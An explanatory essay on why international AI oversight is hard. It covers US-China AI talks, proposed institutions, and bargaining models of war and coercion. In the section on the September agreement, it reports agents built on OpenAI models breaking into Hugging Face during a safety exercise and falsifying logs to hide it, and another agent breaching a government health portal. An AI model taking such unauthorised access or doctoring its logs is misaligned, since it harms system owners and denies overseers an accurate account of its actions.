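# Negotiated settlements between major powers and international AI safety institutions

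## What a standoff over AI oversight is, and where matters stand in December 2026

An international AI safety institution is a body that several states create to set, check or enforce limits on dangerous AI development. As of December 2026, no such institution has the power to inspect anything. Proponents often have in mind something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites in states that have accepted its safeguards. The states whose AI programmes matter most are also best able to refuse oversight, a problem the IAEA faced with nuclear programmes. A standoff is a dispute in which such a state refuses the institution's demands and neither side will yield on the terms on offer. A settlement is an agreed exchange of concessions that ends the standoff, with or without a signed treaty.

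States have settled disputes of this kind over nuclear and chemical weapons but not over AI, because no institution yet has the authority to make the demand that would start such a dispute. Knowledge of the subject therefore comes from a short factual record, a larger set of proposals, and inference from arms control.

### The parties and what each can refuse

A state that develops advanced AI can refuse access. Training the strongest models takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. Large stocks of chips sit in large buildings with heavy power lines, so many ideas for oversight begin with inspecting these buildings, and the state can turn inspectors away. It can also decline to join the institution, or leave it later.

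The rivals of a state under pressure to open its sites can withhold trade and technology, and they can refuse to lift penalties they have already imposed. They can also refuse to open their own sites, but that gives the state an easy public argument for keeping its sites closed.

The institution has only the powers that its members grant. It can refuse to certify that a state is complying, which matters a lot if the members have tied penalties to its reports. But its inspectors are citizens of particular countries and its money has to come from someone, so a host state may suspect that a rival is using the institution to spy on the host, slow it down or gain power over it.

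Private companies, rather than government ministries, hold most of the leading AI models and their training records, and employ the engineers who understand them. This arrangement has no counterpart in most of nuclear history. A government cannot pass on information that companies have not given it. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that Washington and Beijing would each need a domestic system requiring big AI companies to report accidents before the two governments could warn each other about them.

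### A refused inspection, step by step

Suppose a state is building the largest AI training site in the world, and an institution that its rivals support asks to inspect the site. The inspectors want to count the chips and read records of how they have been used, to check that no training run has exceeded an agreed limit. The state refuses. Its rivals announce that they will cut off the chips and equipment it still buys abroad unless it admits the inspectors within ninety days.

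That announcement is a threat. Like most threats, it carries an unspoken assurance, which is a promise not to harm or exploit the other side if it complies. Here, the assurance is that the cut-off will not happen if the state lets the inspectors in. Without it, the state would have no reason to admit them and reveal its secrets, because it would expect to lose the chips either way.

The refusal could have several explanations, which look alike from outside. The state may be hiding a run above the limit. It may have no such run but still fear that an inspector will steal a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or learn about military work in the same building. Or it may expect its rivals to make further demands once they know how far along it is.

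Verification means that one party, or an institution acting on its behalf, checks whether another is keeping to the agreed rules. At this site, inspectors could do anything from counting chips to reading all the training records. Rivals can be more confident in the host's compliance if inspectors see more, but the host also has to reveal more information.

In one possible settlement, the host lets inspectors count chips and measure power use but keeps them away from its code, and it caps the size of its largest training run. The rivals suspend the cut-off and allow the same count at a site of their own. The institution sends inspectors from countries that neither side objects to. One side or the other could later take back nearly everything in this bargain. The host could resume the large run after the inspectors leave, and the rivals could restore the cut-off after they have learned what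 they wanted to know. So each side will sign only if it finds the other's promises credible, meaning it believes the other will have an interest in keeping them or be unable to break them.

### The bodies that exist

The closest things to a world body for AI are the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations General Assembly set up in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of research on AI's risks and effects. Its mandate covers only non-military AI, and the Assembly asked it to inform policy without prescribing any. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body has inspectors or can require a state to hand over information.

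Several governments also run institutes that test advanced models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Nine countries and the European Union formed a network of these institutes in November 2024 to compare testing methods. China was not a founding member. The institutes see unreleased models mostly because developers choose to share them, and the network has no authority over developers.

China has its own proposed institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang put forward at a Shanghai conference in July 2025. The proposal emphasised shared development, common standards and help for poorer countries. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). Such a body could give its members technology and a voice, but the proposal did not offer them a right to inspect anyone's data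 centres, including China's.

No international body can inspect a major power's AI sites today, or compel that country to stop, slow down or disclose anything. The European Union comes closest. Under its AI Act, officials can demand documents from companies that sell general-purpose models in the European market, and can fine those that refuse. But this power works only on firms that want European customers, and the Act exempts military and national security uses, so it would be of little help against a government that wanted to keep its own programme closed.

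### What Washington and Beijing say they want

The US government objects to control by a world body and has put the objection bluntly. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts at "centralized control and global governance" of AI. When the General Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint the members of the scientific panel, the United States was one of two countries to vote against. President Donald Trump has since declared opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, though Trump also told the Shenzhen summit in November that "we have to watch it". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI in general.)

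The United States resists international oversight of AI because it is racing China to develop the technology. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said on November 20, as reported in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, instead wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. But the executive branch conducts the negotiations, and it objects more to a central authority than to rules in general. It has been willing to deal with China directly, and it has backed texts in the Group of 20 (G20), the forum of large economies that the United States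 chairs in 2026, including some in September.

China takes nearly the opposite position on institutions. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussions within the UN about an international body to govern AI. It also opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase Chinese officials use mainly for US export controls. At the White House in September 2026, President Xi Jinping spoke of a shared responsibility to ensure that AI development is "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for China to take a full part in AI discussions and for more countries to have a say.

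None of this amounts to Chinese support for slowing AI development. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position. Xi's own language was more measured, but Trump's account fits the rest of the record. Asia Times found that Chinese state media and commentators read the American request for talks as a sign that Washington feared losing the race, and that they expected tighter controls to follow. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States appears to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage.

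If Chinese leaders share Cui's reading, they would see a limit on large training runs as a rule that keeps China in second place. There is a precedent for refusing on such grounds. After Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen committing them to dialogue on nuclear risks, Global Times promptly argued that three-way arms negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than those of the other two countries.

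### The September agreement

Before the leaders' September meeting, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted that worry about catastrophic risk had pushed AI to the top of the agenda. US and Chinese officials had held one formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under the previous US administration, and little came of it. The new talks began in the days around Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired them, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's United Daily News. Both are economic officials, and the preparations have run through the two countries' trade consultations. The talks are easier to keep going because the trade teams meet anyway, but they are also easier to entangle with tariffs and chips. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) pointed out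 that the talks were under way while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

The US and China each published a three-sentence version of the result, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two side by side. The governments established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House version uses "super intelligence" throughout, while the Chinese version uses "AI". The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to its term. China's foreign ministry then said that it "respects the US side's wording", which Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes, but this stops short of adopting the term.

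A larger gap is the unclear meaning of "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed at once that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Some events of 2026 are candidates. Nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it, and Australia later disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Had the portal been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the breach was an accident or an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, finds it unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

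Triolo would set the trigger at an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce far more traffic, because unauthorised access by agents is now fairly common, while hospital shutdowns remain uncommon.

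Chinese negotiators seem to have wanted more than a telephone line. A person close to their side told 玉渊谭天 that the November round should take up a shared grading of AI risks, including what counts as a severe loss of control, and then rules on which events to report, how soon, and with what information. Its commentary adds that there should be some constraint on a party that fails to report. This is the closest the public record of these talks comes to enforcement, and there is no sign that the United States has agreed to it.

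### Bessent's speech, Shenzhen and the November round

Bessent set out the American aims on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about how far the two countries' interests coincide. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later there was still no public word on who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

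Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The meeting produced two results on AI, both reported only orally. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The quotations in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) leave the scope unclear, because Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions" in the same sentence. A rule about any decision would apply to targeting software and drone swarms, while a rule limited to major actions might apply to very little, since few people imagine that a general staff would let a machine start a war unattended. Xi and President Joe Biden had already affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in November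 2024, so the new understanding is broader, but nobody has specified by how much.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported on November 28 that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks mentions it. Xi's published remarks are more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the Xinhua news agency, reports him saying that China and the United States should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

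The other result was Trump's announcement on November 20 that the two leaders would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". This was a change of tone for Trump, who had resisted guardrails in September. The announcement included no details about what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted.

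United Daily News reported on November 21 that the two governments had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for November 27. What that round produced has no known public account. Gilad Abiri had suggested a few days earlier, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that it cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the talks from accidents towards the conduct of laboratories, where an inspection regime would have to begin.

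The real relationship lacks most of the elements of the hypothetical dispute over the training site. Neither country has demanded to inspect the other. The United States does heavily burden China's AI programme with chip export controls, and on November 16 it extended them to remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. But Washington has not offered to lift the controls in return for any limit or inspection, so they hold China back without yet serving as a threat in a negotiation. Assurances are scarcer still. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes the warmest one on record, Trump's remark to Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump has about two years left in office, so Beijing would be rash to concede much in return for that promise.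 Analysts who spoke to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) already saw the chip rules and the shifting politics in Washington as tests of the truce.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact". Announcing the plan on November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

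Independent checks are the part of the compact that matters for a standoff, because they go beyond anything in the US-China agreement. They could mean auditors hired by companies, national institutes that test one another's models, or inspectors with a right of entry, and these differ enormously. Choosing the G20 as the forum includes both the United States and China, which no group of like-minded states could do, but the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce what it agrees. Either country could reduce the compact to principles before signing, or decline to sign.

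### How much more is attainable

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship can bear. McGuire argues that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. A state that expects to catch up in a few years has little reason to accept limits while it is behind, and the leader has little reason to share anything that would help it catch up sooner. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But Chan also notes that Trump's confidence in the American lead helps make talks acceptable in Washington.

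Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but thinks even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with an even more modest step, a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

McGuire also thinks dialogue can build some confidence, so the two camps are closer than they sound. They disagree about whether small steps add up to substantial progress. The record since September supports McGuire's view so far, because the list of subjects has grown from incidents to testing, military decisions and guardrails, while the written commitments have not visibly grown. But two months is a short trial, and some steps that would support Sisson's side require very little trust. Each government could require its own laboratories to report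 serious accidents, and name the officials who will answer the channel, without trusting the other's promises. Deciding what to say in an alert is harder, because a useful warning about a runaway agent would describe what the agent can do and how it got out. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

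## Why a deal that both sides prefer to conflict can still fail

A conflict over AI oversight would harm both sides. If the state in the earlier example keeps its training site closed, it loses imported chips and its rivals lose the sales. Sabotage or war would do far more damage. The two sides could have agreed beforehand to whatever terms the conflict ends on, and avoided these losses. Scholars of war have long asked why states miss such agreements, and many current answers go back to the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

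### The bargain that always exists

Fearon imagines two players who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can start a fight instead. Fighting costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100, so it is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20). Both players therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30 to fighting. Each player's share in such a split is between $30 and $70, and the $40 width of that range equals the total cost of fighting.

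When one side is stronger, the range of deals that both prefer to war shifts in its favor but does not disappear. Suppose state A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each side the equivalent of a tenth of what they are fighting over. A should then accept any share above 50%, and its opponent should concede any share below 70%. This result requires that the states can divide what they dispute, that victory has some true probability (even if they disagree about it), and that their leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake.

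To explain a war, we have to identify what kept the two governments from a settlement they both preferred. The common explanation that both expected to gain more than they lost is not enough, because even if they did, some settlement would have given both more. Fearon suggests private information, commitment problems and, with less conviction, stakes that cannot be divided as possible obstacles.

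### Secrets, bluffs and prizes that nobody can split

If each player in the $100 game feels sure of winning, each values the fight at $80 and no split can satisfy both. Sharing what they know could show that at least one of them is wrong, but each gets a better deal if the other thinks it is strong, so neither can take the other's word. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate but had little effect. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

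A state can lose more by proving its strength than by staying silent. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Explaining this to the Russians might have won concessions, but it would also have revealed how Japan planned to fight.

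A government with an AI system that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks would have to choose between proving it and protecting its advantage, since a convincing demonstration would show the rival which security holes to close. A government without special capabilities would have reason to hint at secret ones. Inspectors can help by checking some of these claims. Costly signals, which are acts that a bluffing state would be unwilling to copy, also help.

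Some disputes seem to allow no compromise because the prize cannot be divided. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains many wars, because states can pay each other, trade one issue against another or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently have over construction contracts. Robert Powell takes the argument further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). He argues that a war over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, and that both sides would prefer a lottery with the same odds but without the destruction of war. A bargain therefore exists even in these disputes, but it can fail because nobody can make the loser accept the result.

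This matters for AI because people often describe the stakes as a single prize. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so, and two states cannot split it. If they drew lots for the right to build the most powerful systems first, the losing government would probably not tell its laboratories to stop or put much trust in the winner's promise to treat it well afterwards.

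### How a shift in power breaks a deal

Powell thinks that scholars have relied too heavily on private information to explain war. After Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia in 1939, British leaders became more certain about the kind of adversary they faced, and more willing to fight. Similarly, an accurate count of a rival's AI chips might show that the rival is about to leap ahead, which would give a worried government a reason to act while it still can. Even with accurate information, the two sides would have a commitment problem, in which a deal that both prefer to conflict fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

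A simplified version of Powell's model shows how this works. Two states compete over influence, trade and security, which the model treats as a single prize worth 1 in every period. The declining state would win a conflict today with probability p, but from tomorrow on only with a lower probability q, because its AI programme will have made the rising state stronger. The winner takes the whole prize, less a share c that the conflict permanently destroys. Both states value a benefit tomorrow at d times the same benefit today, where d is a little below 1. All values below are averages per period, so today has weight 1 − d and all later periods together have weight d.

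If the declining state attacks today, it wins with probability p and keeps the share the conflict has not destroyed, 1 − c. Attacking is therefore worth p(1 − c), which is 0.48 when p = 0.6 and c = 0.2.

The rising state would win a conflict tomorrow with probability 1 − q. It could then secure (1 − q)(1 − c) by force, so it will not settle for less. That leaves the declining state at most 1 − (1 − q)(1 − c) from tomorrow on. If q = 0.05 and c = 0.2, the rising state can secure 0.76, which leaves at most 0.24 for the declining state. The rising state may promise more, but once it is strong it will have no reason to keep that promise.

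It can still be generous today, while it is weak. The most it can do is hand over today's whole prize, which adds 1 − d to the value of the deal. So the declining state attacks if

p(1 − c) > (1 − d) + d[1 − (1 − q)(1 − c)]

With d = 0.9, the right side is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.316, well below 0.48. The declining state therefore attacks, even though its rival has offered everything it has today. If q is 0.4 instead, the right side rises to 0.568 and the deal holds. The break-even value of q is about 0.28.

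In the case that fails, war today would leave the rising state with 32% of the prize on average, so both states would prefer any permanent split that gave the declining state between 48% and 68%. The rising state could sincerely agree to such a split today, but tomorrow it will be able to take 76%, more than any of these splits would give it.

Equivalently, the deal fails when p(1 − c) + d(1 − q)(1 − c) is greater than 1, that is, when the amount one side can seize today plus the discounted amount the other can seize tomorrow exceeds the whole prize. In the example, these amounts are 0.48 and 0.684, which total 1.164.

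Fearon stresses that a state in this position fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect the rival to attack. The figures above also overstate the deal's appeal, because they are calculated as if the rising state will hand over everything it saves by avoiding war. In Fearon's own version, the rising state drives the hardest bargain it can, so the declining state would get only what it could win by fighting tomorrow. The break-even value of q would then rise to about 0.53.

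### Two repairs

One way to save the deal is to slow the shift in power. If the declining state's chance of winning still falls to 0.05, but in four equal steps, the rising state can hand over the whole prize for four periods instead of one. The deal is then worth about 0.50 to the declining state, slightly more than the 0.48 it would get from attacking. With three steps, the deal is worth about 0.45 and fails.

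Making the decline gradual matters as much as delaying it. If the declining state's odds stayed at 0.6 for several periods and then collapsed all at once, it would face the original choice just before the collapse. A pause in AI development would have the same problem if it ended abruptly and everyone started racing again.

Fearon points out that a rising state may even gain by giving up some of its new strength, because it may avoid an attack. In AI, it could cap its largest training run or share a technology. But like giving up a strategic border region, such a concession also weakens the state in the next round of bargaining. Powell finds that these concessions lead to war only if a single one shifts the odds by a large amount. For very patient states, the shift has to exceed c/(1 − c), which is a quarter when c is 0.2. This suggests that a government asked to limit its AI programme would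 find several small limits easier to accept than one large one.

The other repair leaves the shift in power alone and secures the declining state's future share. Suppose the rising state promises it half the prize from tomorrow on. If the promise were certain to hold, the deal would be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 to the declining state. But the declining state can accept some risk. If it expects 0.24 when the promise fails, it will accept the deal as long as it thinks the promise is at least about 70% likely to hold. If it expects the hardest possible bargain after a breach, this threshold is about 83%.

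A promise of 60% of the prize would need only about a 51% chance of being kept, but the rising state would also have more to gain by breaking it. Even with a promise of half, the rising state gives up 0.26 per period by keeping the promise, because it could take 0.76. A penalty for breaking the promise would have to be at least that large, for example the loss of assets that a third party holds in escrow.

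### What the model leaves out

The model has only two states, each acting as a single decision-maker. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise takes the United States and China as the two primary actors. A third state with a strong AI programme could benefit from a war that weakened the other two, and it would not be bound by their promises to each other. If the two leading states slowed down to keep the balance between them steady, the third might take the lead.

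Leaders also have interests of their own. In an extension of the model, Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose war when victory would help it stay in power, even though a settlement would be better for the country as a whole.

Private firms build most of the leading AI systems. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that the gap between companies and governments matters less than it seems, because a government can buy what companies make and rivals may assume close ties that do not exist. The paper cites evidence that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. Such assumptions make promises harder to give, because rivals may hold a government responsible for a company's system even when the government lacks the control needed to promise anything about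 it.

The model also assumes that AI will shift power and that both sides know by how much. A real government would have doubts, and Patell and Guest list several: a decisive strategic advantage may be impossible, the United States may not be on course to get one, it may not want to use one to threaten other countries' survival, and the advantage may not last. Such doubts make a deal easier. Suppose the declining state in the example thinks its odds might fall to 0.05 or stay at 0.6. Under the same generous assumptions as before, it would attack only if it thought the chance of that fall was above about 59%.

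### How likely is preventive war over AI?

States have often taken preventive action, which is sabotage or attack meant to stop a rival before it grows stronger. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if governments believe artificial general intelligence (AGI) gives a decisive strategic advantage, they have an incentive to go to war to keep it from their adversaries, especially if those adversaries cannot credibly promise not to dominate them. AGI here means systems that match or exceed people across most mental tasks. The paper draws on work by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, and on work by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman.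 Both groups regard preventive war over AI as a serious danger.

AGI can create a commitment problem even if states only believe that it will shift the balance of power. Patell and Guest, who place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range of estimates, add that a government that feared for its country's survival might accept even a risk of nuclear war. As a remedy, Katzke and Futerman propose that states refrain from building superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors instead expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, according to *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025).

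Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a version of which the research organisation RAND published, is at the low end of the range. It examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

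In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that AGI will not free anyone from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A strike that disarmed a well-prepared nuclear power would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody could test it beforehand. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or hide weapons in new places. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion by far richer states. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that loses the AI race will still be very hard to conquer or to coerce on matters it considers vital, so a state that fears losing has less reason to fight today.

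Changing the numbers in the model shows what the disagreement turns on. The table keeps d at 0.9.

| Situation | p | q | c | Value of attacking now | Value of the best deal it can believe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.316 | Attack |
| State that is already weak | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.316 | Deal |
| Monopolist whose rival is catching up | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.64 | Attack |
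| Original example, ruinous war | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.573 | Deal |
| Smaller shift, cheap conflict | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.487 | Attack |

The second and third rows suggest one reason for Burdette and Demelash's ranking. The "declining" state in the model is the one that expects its odds to worsen, which can be the current leader. A leader with a monopoly is strong today and has a lot to lose when its rival catches up, whereas a state that is already far behind would probably lose any war it started.

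The fourth row is closer to Fearon's nuclear case. If conflict would destroy more than about 47% of the prize, no shift in power is large enough to make attacking worthwhile in this model. A nuclear war would surely destroy more than that.

But leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that fear of a disarming first strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike is a technical fantasy. The newsletter Import AI wrote that the race for advanced AI makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". It warned that advisers who explain to governments how much AI could change might themselves raise the danger. Trump's remark that whoever wins the race "wins" suggests that at least one head of government already holds this belief.

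The low estimate still looks right for open war between nuclear powers, because no leader could overlook how much it would destroy. It is less reassuring for sabotage and cyberattacks, where an attacker expects to lose little and can hope to stay hidden. In the last row of the table, where conflict destroys only 5% of the prize, a fall in the odds from 0.6 to 0.4 is enough to break a deal that held when conflict destroyed 20%. The model exaggerates this danger somewhat, since one act of sabotage would rarely settle the whole contest. But an attacker who expects a limited conflict may be wrong about how the other side will respond.

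## How threats weaken the promises that must go with them

A promise can fail to convince even when the balance of power is not shifting. In 1966, the economist Thomas Schelling used the example of a gunman to show why a threat depends on an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also believes "And if you stop I won't," because someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

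*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that scholars have studied threats but neglected the promises that must accompany them. During the Cold War, the hard task was convincing an opponent that one would use nuclear weapons. Few people doubted that either superpower would refrain from attacking if the other stayed where it was.

Criminals face the same problem. In May 2017 hackers linked to North Korea used a program called WannaCry to lock the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. Victims could not doubt the threat, because their files were already locked. But the hackers gave them little reason to think that paying would restore the files, and a week later only about 300 had paid, according to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* (2025) by the political scientist Reid Pauly. Some of the others presumably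 had backups, but a payment rate of roughly one in a thousand is still very low.

States do better than that, though less well than their military strength would suggest. Pauly's *When Do Threats Work?* (2025) cites three counts, in which American threats succeeded 18, 29 and 31 percent of the time. The figure depends heavily on what counts as success. In 21 attempts to force a state to give up nuclear work, the threatening side won at least some concession 15 times, but some of those concessions did not last.

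### Why strength cuts both ways

Some simple arithmetic shows how a stronger threat can work less well. Suppose that a state which refuses a demand will suffer punishment with probability t, and that a state which complies will suffer it anyway with probability r. The punishment does harm H, and the concession itself costs K. On average, refusing costs tH and complying costs K + rH. So the state complies if

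(t − r)H > K

The gap between t and r measures how much the state's own behaviour affects whether it loses its foreign chips. For the government that has closed its AI training site to inspectors, suppose the harm from losing the chips is 100 and the harm from admitting the inspectors is 60. If t is 0.8 and r is 0.1, the left side is 70 and the government opens the site. Now suppose its rivals recruit more countries and write the cut-off into law. The threat becomes more believable, so t rises to 0.95. But a cut-off backed by a large coalition and a law is also harder to lift, so r rises to 0.4. The left side falls to 55, which is less than 60, and the government keeps the site closed.

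The rivals could still win the concession by threatening something worse. If H were 200, the same odds would give 110, far more than the government would lose by conceding. This is why frightened governments sometimes give in to opponents they hardly trust. But if r is as high as t, no threat will persuade them, however severe the harm.

A state with more military and economic power tends to be more willing to start a fight if its target refuses a demand, because it expects to win. It also tends to be more willing to make a second demand after the target has complied, and a weak target can do little about a broken promise. Steps that make a threat more believable therefore make the promise not to carry it out if the target complies less believable, a trade-off Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. A government could prove its good faith by destroying the weapon it is threatening to use, but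 then it could no longer make the threat.

The assurance dilemma resembles the commitment problem in Powell's model, but over a shorter time horizon. Powell's declining state worries about the terms it will get once its rival has grown stronger. A target of coercion may worry that sanctions will still be in place the day after it complies. Cebul and colleagues focus mainly on the risk of further demands, and Pauly on the risk of punishment for the original offence. Either risk makes complying less worthwhile for the target.

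### An invented dispute with China

None of this reasoning shows whether power strengthens threats more than it weakens promises. Cebul and colleagues tested the question in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 US citizens. Each respondent played an adviser to an American president in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses, and American experts take this to mean harassing US patrols. China also says it looks forward to peaceful relations once the dispute is over.

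The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide another group of islands, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam to renegotiate. Respondents then judged how likely China was to challenge the US military presence if Washington refused its demand, and how likely it was to do so later even if Washington conceded. They also chose one of four responses, from accepting the demand to rejecting it even if more than 100 Americans would die.

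The table shows how far each fact moved the average answer. Likelihood answers ran from 0 to 4.

| Fact about China | Belief in its threat | Belief in its assurance | Sum of the two | Willingness to resist (four steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is the stronger side | +0.40 | −0.18 | +0.22 | −0.18 |
| It kept its deal with Vietnam | about 0 | +0.34 | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Strength made China's threat more believable and its assurance less so, as the theory predicts. A record of restraint made the assurance more believable without weakening the threat. This suggests that a strong state can escape part of the dilemma by keeping its word. The record of restraint also made respondents an estimated 13% less willing to resist.

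The results also fit the formula fairly well. The sum in the fourth column corresponds to a change in the gap between t and r. Willingness to resist fell by about 0.85 points for each point the gap widened, whether China's strength or its record widened it. This evidence is only suggestive, because two comparisons on rough scales could agree by chance.

On balance, a stronger China got its way more often, because its strength added more to the threat than it took from the assurance. This result is a problem for the view that American strength explains American failures. The researchers reply that the typical respondent thought China only "as likely as not" to act, which left plenty of room for its threat to become more convincing. When everyone already believes a country's threats, extra strength may add almost nothing to them while still making its assurances less believable. This may well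 be true of the United States, but the experiment did not test it.

The experiment is better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size. China's record explained only about 2% of the variation in how far people believed its assurance. Respondents had nothing at stake, and their fictional advisers told them whether China had kept its word, a question real governments often dispute.

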